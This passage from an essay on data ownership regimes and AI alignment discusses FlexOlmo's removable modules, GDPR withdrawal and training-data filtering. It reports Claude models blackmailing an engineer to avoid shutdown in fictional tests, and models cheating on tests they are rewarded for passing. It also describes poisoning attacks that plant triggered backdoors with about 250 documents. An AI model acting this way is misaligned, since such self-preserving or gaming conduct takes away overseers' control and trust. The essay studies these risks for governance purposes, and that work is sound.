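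The opinion gives developers a way to keep a model they trained unlawfully. If deliberate attacks and ordinary questions are both very unlikely to extract personal data from the model, it counts as anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to its later use. An authority could still penalise the developer for the training. The EDPB warns that a developer cannot simply assert that its model is anonymous, and expects authorities to check. A company that deploys somebody else's model should also check how the developer obtained the data, for example whether it came from a breach.

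In copyright cases, US courts can order a company to stop infringing and to destroy infringing copies. Whether such an order could cover a model depends partly on whether its weights contain a copy, which is still in dispute. A judge may also refuse an injunction if money would compensate the owner, so one memorised article would be a weak reason to destroy a billion-dollar model. The *Bartz* settlement required Anthropic to destroy pirated files, but not any models.

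No published order appears to have made a developer destroy or retrain an entire large language model. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added privacy notices and a way to object to training, but the model's weights stayed the same. The injunction that the Munich court granted GEMA covered only the nine songs' lyrics, but it applied to OpenAI's models as well as to ChatGPT's answers.

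### FlexOlmo, a model with removable parts

Removing data from a model is much easier if the developer planned for it before training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI designed a language model, *FlexOlmo*, for this purpose. Each data owner trains a separate module, which the developer can later switch off.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text and gave a copy to each owner. The researchers acted as the owners, using seven collections that included news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts.

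Each owner then copies the model's feedforward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. The owner trains the copy on 50 billion tokens of its own data and freezes everything else, including the original blocks. Because every owner trains its copy alongside the same frozen model, the trained copies work together even though they were trained separately.

The owner sends the module to the developer but keeps the data. It also sends a router vector, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text the module handles. For each token x, the router gives module i the score

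sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where rᵢ is the router vector and bᵢ is a small handicap that favours the public module unless the match is clear. The model runs the four modules with the highest scores and combines their results:

y = Σ pᵢ Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ(x) is the output of module i, and pᵢ is its weight, which rises with its score. If a newspaper group withdraws, the developer deletes the group's Mᵢ and rᵢ and doesn't have to retrain anything.

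Adding all the modules raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Most of the gain came from subjects where the public model did badly, with mathematics rising from 8.2 to 48.5 and coding from 1.1 to 17.2. Shi and colleagues describe the overall improvement as 41 percent, although these averages give about 24 percent. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little.

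They also compared a smaller version with ordinary models trained on all the data together. It scored 47.8, against 46.3 for an ordinary model that used the same computing and 51.5 for one that used the same data and twice the computing. The separate modules therefore reduced performance slightly.

This is the best technical basis so far for revocable consent, meaning permission that a person can take back after training. It still has several limits:

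- The developer can remove only whole modules. One patient cannot leave a hospital's module unless the hospital trains it again. At the rate of the original training, that would take about 1,800 processor hours, or at least $3,700 at $2 an hour.
- Nothing can be switched off in the public model. If the hospital article was in the web text, it stays.
- Anyone who has downloaded a module can keep using it. Revocation works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers.
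- Traces can spread. If the developer fine-tunes the assembled model, or trains another model on its answers, deleting the module does not undo that.
- Running the full model takes more computing, because each token uses 20 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

Keeping the data with its owner does not keep it entirely private either. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, and it reproduced the text that followed almost exactly in 0.7 percent of cases. The public model, which had not trained on that collection, did so in 0.1 percent of cases, because some continuations are easy to guess. They think the collection was unusually exposed because the module trained on it three times. For sensitive data they recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one document can affect the model.

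No frontier developer is known to sell a model built this way, and no real owner withdrew during the experiment.

### A patient withdraws her records

Suppose the patient from the hospital article is one of 200,000 people who let a hospital share their medical records with an AI company. The company trains a diagnostic model on the records, and a year later the patient changes her mind about sharing hers.

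In the EU she has some rights under any of the four regimes. She can withdraw her consent, and the hospital and the company must then stop using her records on that basis, but the earlier training remains lawful if it was lawful at the time. She can also ask both to erase the files, though an exception for research may apply. She can demand a change to the model only if it still contains her personal data, so she cannot if it is anonymous in the EDPB's sense. If the model has memorised her records, the company may offer a filter or unlearning, and she can complain to the regulator if she thinks that is not enough.

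The legal regime determines what she can demand beyond that:

| Regime | What she can demand | From whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | An end to the use, if her contract lets her cancel | The company that bought the records | If she sold them outright, she has nothing left to cancel |
| Data trust | Enforcement of the trust's deletion terms | The trustee, who then acts against the company | The trustee may be unable to use her GDPR rights for her |
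| Collective licensing or a levy | At most a payment | The collecting society | Copyright does not protect the facts of her illness, and she did not write the records |
| Commons | Removal from the next release, if the rules allow it | Whoever manages the commons | Earlier copies and models remain |

Under a property regime, a careful seller could license her records for two years and require the company to leave them out of every later model. But most people would sign the company's standard contract, and even the careful seller's contract would not bind another firm that bought the finished model.

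A trustee could negotiate better terms in advance. Suppose the trust requires the company to keep its members' records in a separate module and rebuild that module every six months without the records of members who have left. If 1 percent of 200,000 members left each year, the company would remove 2,000 people's records with two rebuilds. The trustee could also hire experts to check the removals, which the patient could not afford.

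A commons can reliably delete a person's records only if it controls access to them. If researchers must work on the records inside a secure system, the managers can delete that person's and know that no other copies exist. If anyone can download the records, the managers can only ask people to delete their copies. Either way, deleting the records doesn't change a model that was trained on them and is already held outside the commons.

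Removing one record among 200,000 would probably make no measurable difference to the model's performance, but retraining would cost the company as much as if it had removed half the data. A right that one person can use at any time is therefore hard to apply to an ordinary model, and advance agreements about modules or regular rebuilding are more practical.

### Dangerous behaviour that nobody owns

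Now suppose the diagnostic model recommends too little pain relief for women. The bias comes from thousands of records that reflect how doctors treated women in the past, so no single patient could fix it by withdrawing a record. If many women withdrew theirs, the model might get worse for women because it would have fewer examples to learn from. The remedy is probably more data or targeted fine-tuning, and owning a record doesn't entitle anyone to demand either.

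Dangerous knowledge presents a similar problem. A developer can leave a file on the structure of the smallpox virus out of the training data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a school chemistry course contains enough to work out formulas for toxic molecules. A textbook publisher has no reason to ask a developer to remove chemistry from a model, and removing it would make the model much less useful.

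The people a model harms may also have no connection with its training data. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* recounts how users discovered in January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. A woman whose picture a user uploaded would need xAI to stop the model from making such images of anyone, because removing her own photographs from the training data would do little to help her.

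Some public authorities can demand that kind of correction. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU's AI Act to require a developer to reduce serious risks from its most capable general-purpose models, and to restrict or recall a model if necessary. This power does not depend on who owns the data. In the US, the FTC can act against unfair products, but its retreat in the Rytr case suggests it will want proof of harm first. People injured by a model can sue, though a court may award them money without ordering the developer to change anything.

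A data trust could fill part of this gap if its founders wrote safety into its terms. The trustee could require the diagnostic company to test for differences in treatment between men and women and fix any it found, and could cut off its access to new records if it refused. Property owners could ask for the same clause, but each would have to bargain for it alone, and a seller who wants the best price has little reason to bargain for strangers' pain relief. A collecting society has even less reason, because its job is to divide the money. The managers of a commons can correct the next release by adding missing records or, as LAION did, removing suspected abuse images, but they cannot make a developer retrain a model on it.

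## Would any of these regimes make AI better aligned?

Correcting a finished model is hard, so what it learns during training matters. A legal regime can improve that only by changing the training data in ways that affect how the model behaves. Researchers have tested the link between data and behaviour, though again mostly with small models.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They filtered some of the corpora to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their simplest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a specialist list. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them harmless.

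The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They scored no better than chance on biology questions that stood in for weapons knowledge when they could not see the possible answers. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

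This is better than most unlearning methods achieve, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of the original training, and a determined group could train on more. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it, as a web search might. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), nobody yet knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters tokens instead of documents, which might spare the harmless parts of a text.

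Filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That makes sense, because a developer can leave out most of virology, but examples of lying appear throughout novels, court reports and history books.

### Stories about AI

A great deal of writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether a model trained on such text is more likely to act that way itself. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed mainly in how much they learned about AI and from what sort of text. For two of them, the team generated documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. Each model then answered 4,174 questions that offered one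 aligned and one misaligned action. These are the shares of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training data | Questions the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 and 51 percent rates may reflect confusion as much as bad intent. The fall to 9 percent is much harder to explain as guessing, and it carried over to questions that the added documents did not cover. Adding good examples also worked far better than removing bad ones.

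Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model trained with extra stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily suppress behaviour the model has already learned to represent.

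OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging test on a model about the size of its o4-mini. After pretraining, the company trained the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks such as mathematics and coding. On the original questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but by less. In realistic conversations and multi-step tasks, whether the model had seen good or bad documents made no consistent difference. More reinforcement learning had a larger effect than either kind of document.

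Anthropic had more success with different documents. In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on machine-written documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

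A difference in training may explain why the two companies' results seem to conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which could reinforce what the model learned from the documents, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The effects of good documents may therefore last only if later training encourages the same behaviour.

An experiment with a fictional shipping business supports that reading. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about a dispatcher who follows a charter of fair rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the profitable one. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured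 profit, the model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

Introducing values earlier in training might make them more durable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about a tenth of a corpus, each written as if by an AI reflecting on the document in light of a set of principles. Models that saw the comments throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that saw them only at the end. The difference was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 for a 3-billion-parameter model, which also trained on five times as much text. But Tice and colleagues had found that late additions gave most of the benefit, so the best timing is still unclear.

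### A few hundred bad documents

Corrupting a model may take very little planted text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish when given a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

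Producing gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, and more training on clean text weakened a similar one. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that planted behaviour survived a full round of clean post-training in tool-using models of up to 4 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant for frontier models, but if it does, a bigger corpus alone offers little protection.

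### What owners would sell

Under a property regime, a virology publisher would decide whether to sell its archive to AI developers, and would profit from the sale. The archive contains the kind of dangerous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues' filter would remove. It may also be worth a lot to a developer, since Fan and colleagues found that medical sites were among the few sources whose absence weakened a model. A publisher who wants the best price has no reason to recommend leaving the archive out.

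Sellers of other goods also profit from risky sales, and the law restricts those sales without abolishing ownership. Lawmakers could do the same for data. Property rights may also help against data poisoning, because a developer that buys from known sellers can ask where the text came from and sue if the answer was false. That protection depends on the seller knowing who wrote the text. A newspaper group does, but Reddit licenses posts that almost anyone could have written.

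Owners could also refuse to sell their data because of safety concerns. A researcher who writes detailed accounts of how an AI might deceive its overseers could keep those accounts out of training, and a novelist could do the same with a story about a murderous computer. But in Tice and colleagues' experiment, removing such text helped less than adding better text, and a right to refuse doesn't let owners require developers to add anything.

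### Whom a trustee must protect

Suppose an AI company offers a trust $2 million for the medical records of its 200,000 members. The trustee thinks the resulting model would be safe for the members but could help a stranger develop a poison. If she refuses, each member forgoes $10. If the trust's terms mention only the members' interests, the members may have a claim against her.

An English court faced a similar conflict in 1984, when some trustees of the mineworkers' pension fund wanted to rule out investments abroad and in fuels that competed with coal. The judge held that trustees must put their beneficiaries first, which for a pension fund normally means their financial interests. A person injured by the AI company's model who is not a beneficiary usually could not enforce the trustee's duty, because the trustee owes it to the beneficiaries.

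The founders can avoid much of this by writing a wider purpose into the trust. In England, a charitable trust has to benefit the public, and the Attorney General can go to court to enforce this. The national trust that Chan and colleagues proposed makes the public the beneficiary. Size would also help, since a trust with 20 million members would include many of the people at risk. The trustee would still have to decide how much of the members' money to give up for the safety of people outside the trust, and few trustees are trained to judge what a model might do.

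### Paying for everything alike

A levy that pays by length pays as much for a forum post explaining how to run a scam as for an equally long post warning about it. People who plant documents could also earn money from the levy if they registered as rightholders. A levy also removes the right to refuse, so the researcher who wanted to keep her accounts of AI deception out of training would have to keep them from readers too.

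A fund that paid authors more for "safe" writing would need officials to decide which writing was safe, and a government could use that power to cut payments to its critics. It is better to keep payments to authors neutral and spend a separate share of the fund on data that improves AI behaviour. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 processor hours, or $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. One percent of a $100 million levy fund would pay for 25 such runs a year, and the results could be open to every developer.

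### Openness and poisoning

Outside researchers can find faults in an open corpus, as they did in LAION. Open Future's *Commons Based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024) treats such findings as a reason to set rules for governing datasets. But an attacker can also inspect a commons, study its filters and contribute to it.

Inspection alone is unlikely to catch a small attack. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the corpus held 260 million documents, of which 250 were poisoned. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one.

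A secret corpus is not obviously safer, because most developers draw on the same public web and fewer people check what they collect. The danger comes mainly from accepting text from anyone. A commons in Ostrom's sense has boundaries and monitors, so it can require contributors to identify themselves, keep a history of changes and remove everything a bad contributor added. Common Crawl, which is open access, offers none of these protections against a malicious website.

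### Ratings and conversations

Baines and colleagues' 164 examples had more influence than 190 million tokens of earlier text, which suggests that control over post-training data matters more than the amount of that data implies. Much of this data is people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the answers. A few large companies collect most of it, use it to improve their own models and rarely publish it.

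*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) argues for sharing people's conversations with AI models. These conversations show what people actually ask for, and without them researchers outside AI companies cannot study or improve how models respond to those needs. Preferences also differ between people and change over time, so a dataset collected only once goes out of date.

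Don-Yehiya and colleagues' browser extension records a volunteer's conversations with several chatbots, including ChatGPT. The volunteer can rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and has 24 hours to delete a conversation before it leaves the computer. A program then removes names, addresses and phone numbers, and the team publishes the rest. They warn that no shared text is certain to be anonymous, and that people may keep copies of conversations a volunteer later withdraws.

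By August 2024 the ShareLM collection had over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, largely because it included datasets that others had released. The extension had few users, and ten people took part in its trial. Two earlier projects had closed, including ShareGPT, which gathered more than 400,000 conversations and published 90,000. OpenAI stores tens of billions of chats, at least 4,000 times as many as the ShareLM collection has.

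The GDPR's right to move personal data could make more of it available for training, and a data trust could organise the transfers if it had the power to exercise its members' rights.

Open feedback also lets outsiders check what a model will learn from it. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked an open model through post-training and found that safety-related values strengthened when it learned from example answers but weakened when it learned from comparisons between answers. They could predict the second change fairly well from the comparison data before any training (a correlation of 0.74). Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can run the same check on ChatGPT or Claude, because it requires the comparison data.

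But more feedback does not guarantee better behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A public pool of the same ratings would contain the same bias, though more people could look for it. Poisoning is also a concern, because Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the data. An open pool would need to know who its raters are, which is difficult for a project that promises them anonymity.

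### Data rules written for safety

Nobody designed the four regimes to make AI safe. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, start from safety instead, and ask how control over data could help governments monitor and limit dangerous models. They put forward five main measures:

- canary tokens, unusual strings that data producers hide in their text to detect unauthorised use
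- filters that remove malicious content before pretraining and post-training
- compulsory reports on datasets from developers and sellers
- better security for datasets and for the software that generates them
- identity checks by sellers on the customers who buy their data

Some of these measures fit certain regimes better than others. A company that licenses virus research can check its buyers because it already signs contracts with them, and so can a trustee or a collecting society. A commons that anyone can download has no customers to check, unless it controls access as Harvard did at first. A filtering rule doesn't depend on anyone owning the data. Lawmakers could require filtering without changing copyright law, and the rule would bind developers whether or not training is fair use.

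*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that governments focus too much on the largest models. A small model trained on well-chosen data can be dangerous too, so the paper recommends that regulators consider models and datasets together. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) also calls for rules on what data developers may accumulate and for what purposes, and notes that China already requires training data to come from lawful sources.

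Data is easy to copy and hide, so *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes pairing data rules with oversight of computing. Large training runs need so many processors that authorities can detect them, but monitoring the processors does not show what the model is learning. Dataset reports could provide that information if inspectors had the power to check them. Small runs on dangerous data, the concern raised in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, would still be hard to detect.

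Developers can produce machine-written data privately, which weakens these rules further. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that such data could help malicious developers and let a model's values drift. They also see it as a way to reinforce good values, much as Anthropic's stories did.

### Data rights as a brake

If frontier AI is advancing faster than people can make it safe, expensive data might give them more time. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss scarce data as something that could slow scaling. Copyright owners would then slow AI for their own reasons, without any government having to agree on a pause.

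How long this would delay a laboratory depends on the price. Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion for training and its budget doubles every year. A $50 million licence would leave $950 million for computing, a delay of about 27 days. A million books at the HarperCollins price would cost $5 billion, so the laboratory would need $6 billion to buy them and still spend $1 billion on computing. It would reach that budget in about 2.6 years. But it would probably just train without the books, since small models lost little performance when developers respected opt-outs. A 1 percent levy on sales would hardly slow it.

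The brake would also stop careful developers before careless ones, because rightholders can more easily sue a company that publishes its corpus than one that trains secretly or abroad. Open Future (2025) adds that access to restricted, proprietary data already gives some developers an advantage over open ones.

Safety research depends on cheap data. O'Brien, Tice, Minder and their colleagues all trained on large public corpora containing web text that nobody paid for. A $50 million licence would have cost 1,250 times as much as the computing for one of Tice and colleagues' models, and the experiments would not have happened.

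Lawmakers could exempt research, as EU copyright law partly does, or apply the rules only above a certain size, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest to spare small firms. These exemptions address most of the objection about research. But a size threshold would also exempt small models trained on dangerous material, so the filtering and security rules would need a different threshold from the licence fee.

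Slower progress might not make models safer either. A laboratory that runs short of human text has more reason to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Many researchers consider this more dangerous than training on human text.

### Do rewards matter more than data?

A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, no matter which books it trained on or who owned them. On this view, misalignment comes mainly from the goals developers set in training, so reforming data ownership would do little about it.

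OpenAI's experiment is the best evidence for this position. Its documents about well-behaved AI brought no overall improvement across tests such as programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Baines and colleagues found something similar when they replaced example answers with reinforcement learning. With examples, their documents made a model choose the charter 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model did, but the difference was 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

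Blackmail seems to have had a different cause. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's rewards had mostly not encouraged it, partly because further reinforcement learning reduced the behaviour even in a model without the special documents. They think Claude's safety training had covered ordinary chats but not tasks where it used tools, so in unfamiliar situations it fell back on patterns from pretraining. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That leaves out the role of safety training, because the same text did less harm where the training was adequate.

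The sceptics' distinction between data and objectives is less sharp than it sounds, because rewards also depend on data. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed according to the language model each was built from.

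Their conclusion about ownership is stronger than their argument about data. Anthropic used its own models to generate the text that improved Claude's behaviour, rather than taking it from newspapers, patients or volunteers. One set of about 12,000 stories came to only 30 million tokens. A novelist who withdraws her story about a murderous computer removes one of thousands, while a laboratory can generate kinder stories without asking anyone. None of the four regimes would require it to do so.
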